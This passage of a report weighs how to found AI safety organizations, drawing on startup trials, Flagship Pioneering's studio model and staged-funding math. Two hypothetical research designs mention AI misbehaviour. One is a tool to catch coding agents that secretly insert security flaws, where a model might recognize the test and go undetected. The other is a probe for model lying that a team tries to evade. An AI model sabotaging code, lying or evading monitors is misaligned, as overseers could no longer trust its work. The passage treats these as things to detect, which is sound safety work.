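### Randomized trials of a more scientific method

Stronger evidence comes from Italy, where Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, 2020) randomly assigned 116 new startups to two versions of a ten-session course and followed them for about a year. Both versions taught founders to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. The Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund the research, lists customer interviews and prototypes among the topics. Only one group learned to work like scientists, by predicting how their idea would perform and rigorously testing those predictions, while the other founders assessed their ideas as they saw fit.

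The researchers reported that the scientific group earned more and was more likely to pivot, but no more likely to drop out early. Leaderonomics' *Is There a Scientific Formula For Start-up Success?* lists 19 pivots and 24 dropouts in the scientific group, compared with 11 and 20 in the other. Average revenue was €7,800 in the scientific group and €900 in the other. The medians were much closer, at €1,300 and €500, so a few successful firms produced most of the gap.

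*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined this trial with three more, for a total of 759 firms. Both groups again learned the same tools from the same instructors. In the session on the business model canvas, for example, the comparison group used the canvas to get an overview of the business. The scientific group also had to explain why the parts should fit together and create value for customers, and to derive testable hypotheses.

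One founder in the London trial, who sold consumer electronics, had a theory that customers know little about technology and only want their problem solved. If so, a memory card should sell better when advertised as the solution for a particular device than when listed as a product. The founder advertised some of the cards this way, and they sold much better than the rest. Memory cards grew to a third of the business.

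Research assistants phoned every firm about once a month, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. They asked whether the founders had abandoned the project, how much revenue it had earned, and whether the firm had made a radical pivot, meaning a major change in what it offered or to whom. The table shows how the scientific group differed from the comparison group. A dagger marks differences so large that chance would produce them less than 5% of the time if the extra teaching had no effect.

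| Trial | Firms | Chance of stopping | Radical pivots per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 percentage points | +0.26† | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 percentage points† | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 percentage points | −0.47 | +€3,254† |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 percentage points† | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 percentage points† | −0.05 | +€6,999† |

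The most convincing effect is on whether founders quit. Roughly four in ten founders in the scientific group gave up their project, compared with three in ten of the others, and they quit almost three weeks earlier on average. This fits Yu's finding that companies from accelerators close sooner. Camuffo and colleagues consider the extra closures a benefit, because founders who question their ideas more carefully waste less time on bad ones. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how the abandoned projects would have turned out.

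With more firms to study, the scientific group did not pivot more often overall, although the first trial had suggested that it did. Its founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one radical pivot and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. According to Camuffo and colleagues, founders with a theory have a better idea of where to look next, so they need fewer attempts.

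The revenue figure is less reliable. Many firms earned nothing during the trials, while one earned almost €1.5 million, about an eighth of the total revenue of all 759 firms. Each group had around 380 firms, so that one firm raised its own group's average by about €3,900, more than half of the measured effect.

The trials show that founders who learn to interview customers make different decisions if they also write down what they expect, and why, before collecting evidence. They do not test the interviews themselves, because both groups learned to do them. A fairly small change in habits seems to have been enough, since the course raised the research assistants' ratings of how scientifically founders made decisions by only about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. A new AI safety organization could adopt this part of the method with very little money or effort.

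### The objection that customers ask for faster horses

Some critics think lean startup sends founders to customers too early. They quote a remark often attributed to Henry Ford, that customers would have asked for a faster horse. *Lean startup and the business model* (Felin, Gambardella and colleagues, 2020) compares the method to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Founders who need quick feedback will favor products that customers already understand and that are cheap to mock up. These tend to be small improvements that competitors can also see. The feedback then pushes founders toward even more familiar products, and a series of small pivots is unlikely to lead to a radical idea.

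They want founders to start with a theory of an unsolved problem and how to solve it, then design experiments around that theory, even expensive ones. Customers would still have the final say, but until then founders could see whether skilled people would leave good jobs to join them and whether anyone would fund the work. In AI safety, such support seems like weak evidence. Staff and funders in a small field often share the same assumptions, and they may back a founder mainly because the founder shares them too.

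Felin, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Scientific Method for Startups* that customers disagree with each other and that interviewing more of them produces more disagreement, so founders need a theory to decide whom to listen to. The paper also notes that founders can test some assumptions without customers, such as whether a critical technical problem is solvable. Researchers already know how to run that kind of test.

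In *Lean Startup and the business model*, a reply to the paper with the same main title, Bocken and Snihur (2020) agree that lean startup is a poor way to come up with ideas, but say that it was never meant for that. Founders bring the idea, which can be as radical as they like, and use the method to test the assumptions behind it. The founder of Dropbox, for example, used a video to persuade investors before the product was fully developed. Testing can also change the idea. PayPal began as a way for executives to reach company systems securely from a handheld device, and turned to sending money by email after experiments and customer feedback. Bocken and Snihur think that early commitment to a grand theory is the greater danger, and cite the collapse of the online grocer Webvan and the electric-car company Better Place.

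They concede in a footnote that founders can't test some ideas quickly and cheaply because the research has to come first, though founders may still be able to test some of the underlying assumptions. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, since both would have founders state a theory and try to refute it. The trials partly support the critics, because founders did better when they learned to start from a theory. (Gambardella worked on both the trials and the critique.) But more than 70% of the firms were in services, including many food businesses, so the trials provide little evidence about radical inventions.

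The objection matters a lot for AI safety because, as Petersson of Andon Labs noted, the most serious dangers are still to come. A lab's safety staff can describe what slowed their last release, but they can't say from experience whether a test will work on a model more capable than any they have used.

### Testing five assumptions behind an evaluation tool

In a hypothetical example, three researchers want to build a tool that tests whether an AI coding agent deliberately inserts security flaws into the software it writes. Before programming anything, they write down five assumptions, who could refute each one, and the result that would count as a pass.

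| Assumption | Who could refute it | Test | Threshold | Can interviews settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs lack a good test for this behavior | Labs' safety teams | Ask 12 people at four labs how they checked their last coding agent | 7 describe the gap before the team mentions it | Yes |
| Labs will use the tool | Labs' safety teams | Test one model for each of the four labs by hand and send a report | 2 labs ask for another test within two months | Largely, if a trial run backs them up |
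| A government institute will rely on the results | Evaluators at a government AI institute | Show 5 evaluators a sample report and ask what would stop them from relying on it | 3 raise no problem that would take more than a month to fix | Largely |
| Someone will fund the first year | Funders | Send three funders a two-page proposal | 1 offers at least $100,000 within eight weeks | Yes, if the team makes a real request |
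| The tool reduces severe risk | An independent research group, in part | Run the tool on 20 models, 10 of which the group has secretly trained to insert flaws | It flags at least 8 of those 10 and at most 1 of the others | No |

The team sets the thresholds in advance because almost any set of interviews contains something encouraging, and if four people out of twelve describe the gap, an enthusiastic founder will remember those four. The team should also ask what people have already done. Most researchers will politely agree that a sabotage test sounds useful, but a safety team that spent three weeks trying to build one has shown that it needs one. A request for a second test is even better evidence, because the lab has to spend some staff time on it.

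I-Corps would require 100 interviews, but there may not be 100 people who could adopt such a tool. Twelve good conversations could cover a large part of the market, so each one needs specific questions.

The first four assumptions are about what particular people need, will do or will pay for, so those people can refute them. The fifth is about AI models and the future. The blind test covers part of it, and a tool that flagged models by tossing a coin would meet both thresholds only about once in 1,700 attempts. Passing would show that the tool can detect sabotage in models that researchers have trained to commit it. A model that learned to sabotage code in some other way, or that recognized the test, might still go undetected.

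Even a tool that detects sabotage well reduces risk only if a lab acts on the results and prevents harm that the lab's other safeguards would have missed. Interviews can help a little in judging whether this will happen, because the team can ask each lab when a bad evaluation result last delayed a release and what happened next. If nobody can think of a case, the tool may produce reports that change nothing. A lab might also release a model sooner because it passed the evaluation, which would make an unreliable tool worse than none.

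Suppose only four of the twelve people describe the gap, while eight complain about reading long logs of their agents' actions. The first assumption has failed, and the obvious pivot is to a tool that summarizes logs. Labs would probably use it, and a funder might pay for it. But the fifth assumption was about catching sabotage, and a summary that saves engineers time could leave out the one line that reveals it. The team would need a new argument for how the product reduces risk and a new experiment to test it, such as planting signs of sabotage in the logs and counting how many appear in the summaries.

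The researchers could also decide that the eight interviewees are only asking for better versions of what they already have. In that case they should say why they expect labs to need the sabotage test later, and look for evidence that does not depend on the labs' opinions. For example, they could plant flaws in code and run it through the kinds of checks the interviewees described. If the checks missed most of the flaws, the team could show the result to the same eight people and ask again. If the checks caught nearly all of them, the eight were probably right that their existing checks are enough, at least for today's models.

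## Flagship Pioneering: building companies around a scientific hypothesis

Some ideas have no customers to interview, because nobody yet knows whether the science will work. Flagship Pioneering, based in Boston, specializes in such ideas. Its scientists imagine a medicine or technology that does not exist, try to show that it can't work, and build a company around it if they fail. Noubar Afeyan, a biochemical engineer, founded the firm in 2000 after ten years of running a company that made laboratory instruments. *Noubar Afeyan on the Flagship model for ‘entrepreneuring’* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025) reports that Flagship has launched 118 companies in 25 years and employs about 600 people. It raises money from investors much as a venture capital firm does, but spends it on its own ideas.

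### From a "what if" question to a company

Flagship begins with an exploration, which starts from a question such as "What if this could be done?" A small team assumes a scientific advance that nobody has made, then works out what product it would allow and who would benefit. The team writes several of these hypotheses, because Afeyan fears that people who start from one idea never get far from it. The team then asks academics, startup founders and people at large companies what is wrong with each one. Some objections are fatal, such as that the idea breaks a law of physics or that somebody has already done it. The team revises the idea to get around the other objections and shows it to more people.

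This stage involves no laboratory work. In Flagship Pioneering's *Can Breakthrough Innovations Be Made Systematically?*, a December 2019 interview, Afeyan said there was no point in showing that something can be done before knowing who would find it useful. An idea moves to the next stage when the critics can no longer find fault with it.

It then becomes a prototype company, or ProtoCo. Three or four specialists join the original team and run experiments meant to disprove the hypothesis. If the hypothesis survives, Flagship commits much more money and turns the project into a NewCo, a company with a name and a growing staff. A NewCo usually develops a platform, a technology that could lead to many products. The company becomes a GrowthCo when Flagship opens it to outside investors. The yearly counts below come from Flagship Pioneering's *Process*, and Afeyan gave the times and costs in the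 2019 interview.

| Stage | Number started per year | Who does the work | Time and money | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 80–100 | A small Flagship team, with outside critics | No laboratory work | Experts can't find a fatal flaw |
| ProtoCo | 8–10 | Six or seven people | 9–12 months, $1–1.5 million | The hypothesis survives experiments designed to refute it |
| NewCo | 6–8 | A larger team, at first under a Flagship partner | About two years, $25 million or more | Its products are clear and some of the risk is gone |
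| GrowthCo | Not given | The company's own managers | Money from outside investors | None; 25 had gone public since 2013 |

Flagship's accounts differ on when the chief executive arrives. According to the *Process* page, a NewCo recruits its own chief executive and board, while Afeyan said that a Flagship partner leads the NewCo and an outsider takes over when it leaves the firm. Either way, the project is at least a year old by then and may be more than three. Y Combinator, by contrast, chooses founders first, after a ten-minute interview, and expects many of them to change their idea.

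Flagship gives each ProtoCo only a number, not a name, because it wants to be able to close it. Margo Georgiadis, who runs one of the firm's companies, explained in Stanford eCorner's *A Process for Innovation* (2024) that "we don't wanna fall in love with it." Flagship's employment model probably matters more than the numbering. In an ordinary startup, founders who discover a fatal flaw may lose their jobs and years of work, so they have a reason not to look for one. Flagship's scientists can contribute to several companies over time, so they don't necessarily lose their jobs when a project ends.

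Going by the yearly counts, roughly one exploration in ten becomes a ProtoCo, but about three quarters of ProtoCos become companies. Most ideas are therefore dropped in discussion, before anyone has paid for an experiment. Afeyan gave Edgecliffe-Johnson a lower survival rate for the laboratory stage, with six or seven of about 15 ProtoCos surviving each year. At 2019 prices, the eight or nine that fail would cost Flagship $8 million to $13.5 million a year, less than a tenth of what it spends on the survivors once they become NewCos.

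All of these figures come from Flagship, and they do not show whether its companies do better than ordinary biotech startups. There is no comparison group of narrowly rejected startups, as there was in the accelerator studies.

### Killer experiments

A killer experiment is the cheapest test that could show an idea won't work. Flagship's teams are supposed to start with the question most likely to end the project. Researchers are often tempted to start instead with an experiment that will probably work, since a good result helps them publish or raise money.

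The order of the tests can greatly affect the cost. Suppose an idea depends on two assumptions. One has a 90% chance of being true and costs $1 million to test, while the other has a 30% chance and costs $100,000. If the team begins with the expensive test, it will spend $1.09 million on average, because nine times out of ten it also pays for the cheap one. If it begins with the cheap test, it needs the expensive one only 30% of the time and spends $400,000 on average. The idea has a 27% chance of surviving both tests in either order.

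Afeyan said that Flagship would not work on laser fusion or space flight, because verifying anything would cost $100 million.

### How Moderna began

In spring 2010 Robert Langer, a chemical engineer at MIT, met Afeyan to discuss using messenger RNA (mRNA) to turn adult cells into stem cells. mRNA carries a gene's instructions to the part of a cell that makes proteins. Afeyan wondered whether it could instead make a patient's own cells produce a protein drug that would otherwise be made in a factory.

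According to Flagship Pioneering, Afeyan and a colleague, Doug Cole, started an exploration numbered LS18. They questioned scientists from Harvard and MIT, then brought in young researchers from the laboratory of Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of RNA research. The team wanted to know where mRNA would go in an animal's body, how long it would last, and whether enough would get into cells to make a useful amount of protein. After three months they had no easy answers, but they kept going because the possible market was enormous and because so few people had worked on the problem that almost anything they found would be patentable.

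The team then spent six months injecting rats with various modified forms of mRNA. Most of the molecules failed, but a few made the rats' cells produce new proteins, at first in tiny amounts and later in larger ones.

Flagship Pioneering's *Moderna Timeline* dates the main steps:

- **July and October 2010:** Flagship filed the first provisional patents. LS18 took the name Moderna the same year.
- **March 2011:** Stéphane Bancel, who had run the French diagnostics company bioMérieux, joined the board.
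- **October 2011:** Bancel became chief executive, about 18 months after Afeyan's meeting with Langer.
- **December 2018:** Moderna sold shares to the public for about $604 million, at a value of about $7.5 billion.

US regulators authorized Moderna's coronavirus vaccine for emergency use in December 2020. Vaccines had not been a major focus for the company in 2010, but it could turn to them later because its original hypothesis was about a way of making proteins rather than one disease.

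Moderna's history does not fit the four stages neatly. The timeline lists only cell-culture experiments in 2010, with the first animal results in 2011 and 2012. If that is right, Flagship patented and named the invention, and may have hired Moderna's chief executive, before knowing whether it worked in an animal. Some of the science also came from outside the firm. Boston Magazine's *Does Moderna Therapeutics Have the NEXT Next Big Thing?* (2013) traces it to the biologist Derrick Rossi, whose modified mRNA had already made heart cells produce proteins in experiments with Kenneth Chien, a heart researcher. Rossi and Chien founded Moderna with Langer and Afeyan. A safety group that copied Flagship could likewise start from promising university research instead of inventing everything itself.

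### Rubius and Laronde

In the 2019 interview, Harvard Business School professor Pisano asked Afeyan for an example of the process, and Afeyan chose Rubius Therapeutics. It began in 2013 with the question of whether red blood cells could carry drugs. The team's best idea was to use a virus to put a gene into the cells that grow into red blood cells, so that the mature cells would contain a useful protein. In the laboratory, they tried about 50 proteins and measured how much each cell could hold. That amount would determine whether patients needed pints of blood or a small injection. If a patient needs a million copies of a protein, the dose is 10,000 cells at 100 copies per cell, but only ten cells at 100,000 copies per cell.

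Rubius passed these tests, hired senior managers from large drug companies and raised $277 million when it went public in 2018. It lost $167.7 million in 2020, $196.5 million in 2021 and $96.7 million in the first half of 2022, according to Providence Business News' *Rubius Therapeutics files for liquidation and dissolution*. Fierce Biotech's *After last-ditch effort, cellular medicine biotech Rubius moves to dissolve* reports that in September 2022, after seeing new data, the company dropped its leading treatments and cut 75% of its staff. It looked for a buyer or merger partner in November and moved to liquidate the following year.

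The early experiments had shown that the cells could hold enough protein, but not that they would make patients better. That could only be tested in patients, and the company lost more than $460 million in two and a half years before it gave up. Killer experiments can therefore rule out only the failures that a team can test for cheaply.

Laronde, another Flagship company, raised $440 million in 2021 to develop a long-lasting form of RNA. In the summer of 2023, Stat and the Boston Globe found that some of the research behind that fundraising had relied on a faulty laboratory test and poor notes. GEN's *Sail Biomedicines Emerges from Senda and Laronde to Make Programmable Medicines, Allegedly* recounts that the reporters also found Laronde had parted ways with a veteran scientist who had misgivings. Laronde shelved its two most advanced programs. In October 2023, Flagship merged it with Senda,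 a sister company that had raised $226 million. Fierce Biotech's *Flagship's embattled Laronde sets sail with Senda in merger* put the combined funds at more than $700 million. The new company, Sail Biomedicines, laid off staff twice in 2025.

Laronde is the more worrying case for anyone hoping to copy the method, because a culture of trying to kill ideas should have caught a bad test before investors funded the next stage. A studio owns much of the company whose idea it is testing, so it has an incentive to believe good results. Having an outside group repeat the most important experiment before each large investment would provide some protection.

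### Pisano's objection and the industry's reply

Years before the interview, Pisano had criticized the whole biotech industry. Pisano (2006), in *Can Science Be a Business?*, noted that the industry had attracted more than $300 billion over 30 years. Wilan's *The Benefit of Longer-term Biotech Deals* reports that Pisano called it a failed experiment because public biotech companies had together made almost no money. In 2004 they had an operating income of about $2.5 billion on sales of just over $35 billion, and without Amgen, one of the largest, they would have made a loss.

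Pisano explained the problem in *Gary Pisano*, an interview with strategy+business. A chip designer knows the system a chip has to fit into, but nobody understands the human body that well, so drug developers still work largely by trial and error. A drug takes about ten years and $1 billion to develop, while most venture investors plan for about three years. Investors limit their risk by putting each idea into its own small company. This separates specialists who should be working together, and each new company has to learn everything from the beginning. When a drug fails, its developer usually abandons the data, and competitors later make the same mistake. Pisano wanted fewer companies with a wider range of skills, closer long-term alliances and more sharing of failed results.

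J. Leslie Glick, a business adviser, replied in the trade publication GEN (2007) that the industry was working well. Research costs per new drug at public biotech companies had fallen from $2.0 billion in 1985 to $1.2 billion in 2004. An investor who bought shares in all 340 biotech companies that went public from 1979 through 2000 would have earned about 15% a year, compared with 12.6% from the S&P 500. Glick thought it was normal for a few big winners to dominate an industry and didn't see this as a sign of a broken business model.

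Those figures show that investors did well, but they only partly answer Pisano. Over the same period, the 20 largest drug companies cut their cost per drug from $4.3 billion to $1.3 billion, so the small companies ended up only slightly ahead. Smaller companies compare better in newer data. L.E.K. Consulting found that in 2024 the 15 largest drug companies produced 0.1 new drugs per $1 billion of research spending, while all the others produced 0.3, though both rates had been falling.

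Flagship avoids part of the problem Pisano described, because the same scientists, lawyers and managers can carry lessons from one company to the next. A safety studio would have the same advantage, and it could also publish its failed experiments, which would be costly for a biotech firm that hopes to profit from what it learns. In a field with few researchers, a good account of why an idea failed could save another group a year of work.

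### What a safety version would need

A safety studio would need its own research team before it had founded any organizations. More than half of Flagship's staff are scientists, engineers or doctors. The studio could begin with perhaps ten researchers, but they would need many hypotheses if only about one in ten reaches an experiment.

One hypothesis might be "What if we could tell when a model is lying by looking inside it?" Researchers can already train a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for a particular pattern. The killer experiment would be to build a probe that catches lies in a freely available model, then give a second team two weeks to train the model to lie without setting it off. If the second team succeeds, the studio can drop the idea, having lost perhaps $50,000. If the team fails, the studio has learned only that the probe withstood one team's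 attack on one model. Rubius's laboratory results were also incomplete, but Rubius could eventually test its treatment on patients. The studio would have to wait for more capable models before it could test the probe on them.

The studio would also have to close projects whose researchers still believe in them. This is easier if those researchers have another project to join. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds, argued in 2026 that how many people try to found an organization depends partly on what the attempt costs them. A studio that keeps paying its staff after a project fails greatly reduces that cost.

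A safety studio would need someone to fund its failed projects, but these need not cost much. In a hypothetical budget, ten researchers cost $3 million a year and test five prototypes, which cost a further $600,000 each. Two survive and receive $5 million each to become organizations. The three failed prototypes account for $1.8 million of the $16 million total. Flagship can hope that another Moderna will repay such losses, but a safety studio would probably depend on a donor who accepts that three of every five projects will close. Such a donor might also want to release the money in stages, as biotech investors do.

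Even with all this, a safety studio would lack three things that make biotech companies worth building.

Patents let a company publish a discovery and still profit from it. Flagship files about 700 a year. A safety method does the most good if every AI developer can use it, so charging for a patent license could work against the purpose of the research.

Alignment research has no authority equivalent to a drug regulator, whose approval test shows whether a drug works. Moderna's vaccine showed 94.1% efficacy on the primary measure of success in its final trial. Flagship Pioneering also has a unit that develops individual medicines, and its later stages follow regulatory steps such as filing for permission to begin human trials.

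Large buyers can pay for a promising drug long before it is finished. AstraZeneca partnered with Moderna in 2013, and in April 2020 a US government agency awarded Moderna up to $483 million to speed up work on its coronavirus vaccine. By contrast, the likely buyers of an alignment method are a few AI developers that have their own safety teams and can use published research for free.

### Safety groups that work partly this way

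AE Studio, a software consultancy founded in 2016, can pay for failed research without a donor because it funds its own alignment team with profits from client work. The team pursues several ideas that the company thinks other researchers have neglected, including self-other overlap, a training method meant to reduce deception by making a model represent itself and others more similarly. The company says in a hiring notice that it sold one of its internal projects for millions of dollars. It therefore has the research team, ideas and money, but its alignment page lists research papers and clients, not safety organizations it has created. The research budget also depends on consulting profits, which could fall just when the research needs more money.

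Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit with an investment fund, creates organizations but usually seems to start from people. Founder Lodge's profile *Halcyon Futures* says that it makes grants, advises leaders who are changing careers and incubates nonprofits and companies. In the profile, its founder, Mike McCormick, who previously worked in venture capital, says Halcyon helped founders launch more than 20 organizations and companies in two years. Halcyon also mentors fellows in the MATS training program. According to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, fellows working on products and new organizations have full freedom to choose a project and are expected to arrive with rough ideas of their own. This part of Halcyon's work is therefore closer to an incubator's than to Flagship's.

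The Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, set out a plan closer to Flagship's in a job notice, *Researcher (General)*. It proposed to find gaps in work on extreme risks, decide which organizations should exist, and then recruit and fund founders for them. It hoped to help create three to five organizations a year for five years. Its researchers would ask experts for criticism, look for ways each idea could do harm, and judge founders' proposals. The plan resembles Flagship's explorations and charity programs that choose the idea first, but it has no equivalent of the ProtoCo, in which a paid team spends a year trying to refute the idea by experiment.

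The foundation's 2025 fellowship came closer to that. Fellows received stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 and spent 12 weeks on pilot projects using AI to improve human reasoning and coordination. In the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, fellows scoped the projects within an area the foundation had chosen.

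## Staged funding, from biotech to Resolution's $160 million grant

In staged funding, a donor releases money in parts, called tranches, and decides between them whether to continue. This can limit the losses of a donor who expects most projects to fail. Flagship does it within one firm, paying for a ProtoCo's experiments before it commits much more money to a company. A grantmaker can do the same for a safety organization if the work funded by the first tranche produces some evidence about whether the second is worth paying.

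### The terms of a tranche

A staged agreement has to specify how much money each tranche contains, what result the project must achieve to receive the next one (the milestone), who judges that result, and what happens if the project falls short.

Suppose a funder offers $3 million to a new group that wants to detect when AI models are lying. The group gets $1 million immediately. It gets the other $2 million if, within a year, its detector catches at least 80% of the lies in a set of answers that weren't used to develop it, while flagging no more than 5% of the honest ones. A university laboratory with no stake in the grant assembles the answers and does the scoring. If the detector fails, the group receives three months of salaries to write up its work and close.

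A group that scored its own detector could choose easy examples. Without the money set aside for closing down, its staff would have a strong reason to hide bad results in the tenth month.

Venture investors stage funding in two ways, which *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) calls milestone financing and round financing. In milestone financing, the first contract sets conditions for later payments, such as a level of revenue, a number of patent filings or a working prototype, and the investor must pay if the company meets them. If the company doesn't, the investor can stop funding it, though the two sides may still agree on new terms. In round financing, the investor commits only to the current tranche, and the two sides negotiate each later one separately. An ordinary grant that may be renewed works much like round financing.

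Milestones protect founders as well as investors. A company that runs out of money and can't find another investor may have to accept whatever its current one offers, unless an earlier contract already fixed the terms. Bienz and Hirsch studied the contracts for 464 funding rounds at 290 German companies between 1991 and 2004. They found that the two sides relied more on milestones when they expected the founder to be in a weak bargaining position later, but only as far as the work was predictable enough to define them in advance.

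Many safety nonprofits have one large funder, so they could benefit from that protection. But if their research is exploratory, neither they nor the funder may be able to say what a good result will look like in a year.

### What the interim test is worth

A simple formula shows when staging pays. A project has a first stage that costs c1 and a second that costs c2. With probability p the project is good, and completing it produces something worth X. Otherwise it produces nothing. Between the stages the funder runs a test, which a good project passes with probability s and a bad one with probability f. The funder pays for the second stage only if the project passes. On average, the funder gains

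V = −c1 + p × s × (X − c2) − (1 − p) × f × c2

The funder always pays c1. The middle term is the gain from good projects that pass, and the last term is the money wasted on bad projects that pass.

In the following example, the first stage costs $1 million and the second $9 million. The project has a 10% chance of being good, and success would be worth $80 million. A charitable funder would therefore pay at most $80 million for the result if success were certain.

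| Interim test | s | f | Calculation, in millions | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the funder commits all $10 million at once | 1 | 1 | −1 + 7.1 − 8.1 | −$2 million |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | −1 + 7.1 − 0 | +$6.1 million |
| Fairly good | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1 + 5.68 − 1.62 | +$3.06 million |
| Toss of a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 + 3.55 − 4.05 | −$1.5 million |

The funder should turn the project down if there is no test, but a fairly good test makes it worth starting. If the test is no better than a coin toss, the funder should keep the $1 million, even though the money would still be split into two tranches. Staging is therefore worth only as much as its interim signal, the evidence about eventual success that the funder has when it decides whether to continue.

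The second stage costs $9 million for a chance at $80 million, so it is worth paying for only if the project's chance of being good is above 11.25% (9 ÷ 80). The project starts at 10%. Out of 100 such projects, the fairly good test would pass 8 of the 10 good ones and 18 of the 90 bad ones. A project that passes has a 31% chance of being good (8 ÷ 26), and one that fails has a chance of less than 3%. The coin flip leaves every project at 10%, which is too low to justify the second stage.

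Even a crude test can help. If it passes 80% of good projects, it can also pass up to 58% of bad ones before the funder starts to lose money. But founders who might lose their funding have a reason to make their results look better than they are. Bienz and Hirsch call this window dressing and note that it is more likely when the evidence is soft, which is often when investors most want to stage their funding. If skillful reporting raised the share of bad projects that pass from 20% to 60%, without changing the share of good ones that pass, V would fall from $3.06 million to −$0.18 million.

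Waiting for a decision can also reduce a project's value. Bienz and Hirsch think careful negotiation can keep this loss small. It may be larger in AI safety, because a method is worth much less if it arrives after companies have deployed the systems it was meant for. If a pause between tranches reduced the value of success by a tenth, to $72 million, V would fall to about $2.4 million.

Staging can do harm when the funder already has good reason to believe in a project. If the chance of success is 50% instead of 10%, committing all the money at once is worth $30 million. Stopping projects that fail the fairly good test would reduce this to $26.5 million, because one good project in five fails it. A project that failed would still have a 20% chance of being good, so the funder ought to pay for the second stage anyway.

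### What investors and drug companies do

Venture investors seem to monitor most closely the companies they know least about. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors monitored a company more often if its industry had few physical assets and spent heavily on research. This makes sense because an investor can sell a failed company's factory but will get little for its unfinished research. Monitoring also gave investors regular chances to stop funding companies that were unlikely to go public.

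A research nonprofit's assets are almost all intangible, so by this logic a funder should check on it often. However, the study describes how investors behave and does not show that frequent checks improved their returns. The investors could also eventually learn from the market whether they were right about a company, by seeing whether it managed to sell its shares to the public.

Drug development produces clearer interim evidence. A Phase I trial usually tests whether a drug is safe, a Phase II trial tests for signs that it works, and a Phase III trial may involve thousands of patients. A company can stop after any phase. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) cites average costs at large drug companies of about $15 million, $24 million and $86 million for the three phases, in 2000 dollars.

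Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that public companies began testing between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with small ones, which had revenue of $30 million or less and typically one or two drugs in development. They also split the small companies into those with less than $30 million in cash and those with more.

| Company | Drugs in Phase I | Reached Phase II within two years | Of those, reached Phase III within three more years |
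|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Small, with little cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Small, with plenty of cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

The small companies with plenty of cash took three quarters of their drugs into Phase II, and only one of those 31 drugs went further. Tumors shrank in about 6% of patients in the small companies' Phase II trials, compared with 12% in the established companies' trials.

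Guedj and Scharfstein think that managers of small companies keep weak drugs alive because stopping could cost them their company. They count the company's survival as a private benefit to its managers. In the earlier example, a project with a 10% chance of success after its first stage will lose $1 million on average if it continues (10% of $80 million, minus $9 million). Managers will continue anyway if keeping the company going is worth more than $1 million to them. A manager at a large company has less reason to do this because the company has other drugs to develop. A small company with little cash has to persuade outsiders to pay for the next trial, which makes it somewhat harder to keep a weak drug going.

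Guedj and Scharfstein found little evidence that the small companies were instead taking bigger risks for bigger rewards. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and the seven drugs that small companies brought to market averaged $108 million in sales in their third year, compared with $204 million for the established companies' drugs. Having a partner, usually a large drug company, made little difference to whether a small company went on to Phase II.

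Reluctance to stop is probably only part of the explanation. The cash-rich companies got only 1 of their original 41 drugs to Phase III in the time allowed, while the established companies got 22 of 139. If both groups had started with equally good drugs and run their trials equally well, pushing more drugs into Phase II should not have left fewer in Phase III. The cash-rich companies may have had worse drugs from the start or less skill at running trials, and some may have been unable to afford Phase III.

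The study also left out private companies, many of which probably had venture investors who released money in stages. Guedj and Scharfstein note that such investors could stop weak drugs sooner, or could push them forward because a company with a later-stage trial is easier to take public.

Still, the pattern should worry anyone who funds a new safety organization for several years to pursue one research idea. The founders will see the early results first and will usually interpret them for the funder. Unlike Flagship's scientists, they may have no other project to move to.

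### Patient funding for scientists

Frequent checks have a drawback in exploratory research, where a good idea can look bad for years. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, gives the scientists it appoints a lot of freedom, tolerates early failures and rewards long-term success. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, reviews its grants more often, defines the expected results in advance and is less forgiving at renewal.

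HHMI appoints scientists who are already successful, so a simple comparison would favor it. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists with similar records and compared how each group's work changed over time. After their appointments, the HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group and explored newer lines of research. They also published more papers that attracted fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work.

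The comparison can't fully separate the effect of patient funding from other benefits of an HHMI appointment, such as prestige and freedom. HHMI may also have noticed promise that did not show in a scientist's record. The scientists were established researchers, so patience may work less well with founders who have no record.

In the formula, checking exploratory work too early gives a low s, because many good projects have nothing to show yet. Suppose a test after one year passes only 30% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. With the original numbers, V is −$0.49 million, so the project isn't worth starting. If the funder pays for a second year before deciding, the first stage costs $2 million instead of $1 million. But if the later test passes 80% of good projects and still 20% of bad ones, V rises to $2.06 million. The second year is worth funding here because it improves the signal.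 A first tranche that is too small weakens the signal, since it can keep a team running without ever funding the experiment that would show whether the project works.

Failure has different consequences for the people in the drug study and the HHMI study. An HHMI scientist can drop a bad idea and use the same funding to pursue another, but the manager of a company with one drug may lose the company. A safety funder could therefore be patient with a group of researchers, as the HHMI study seems to support, and still apply the strictness of the drug study by expecting them to drop individual projects often. This would work best in an organization with several projects and a leader willing to close some of them.

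### Resolution's grant

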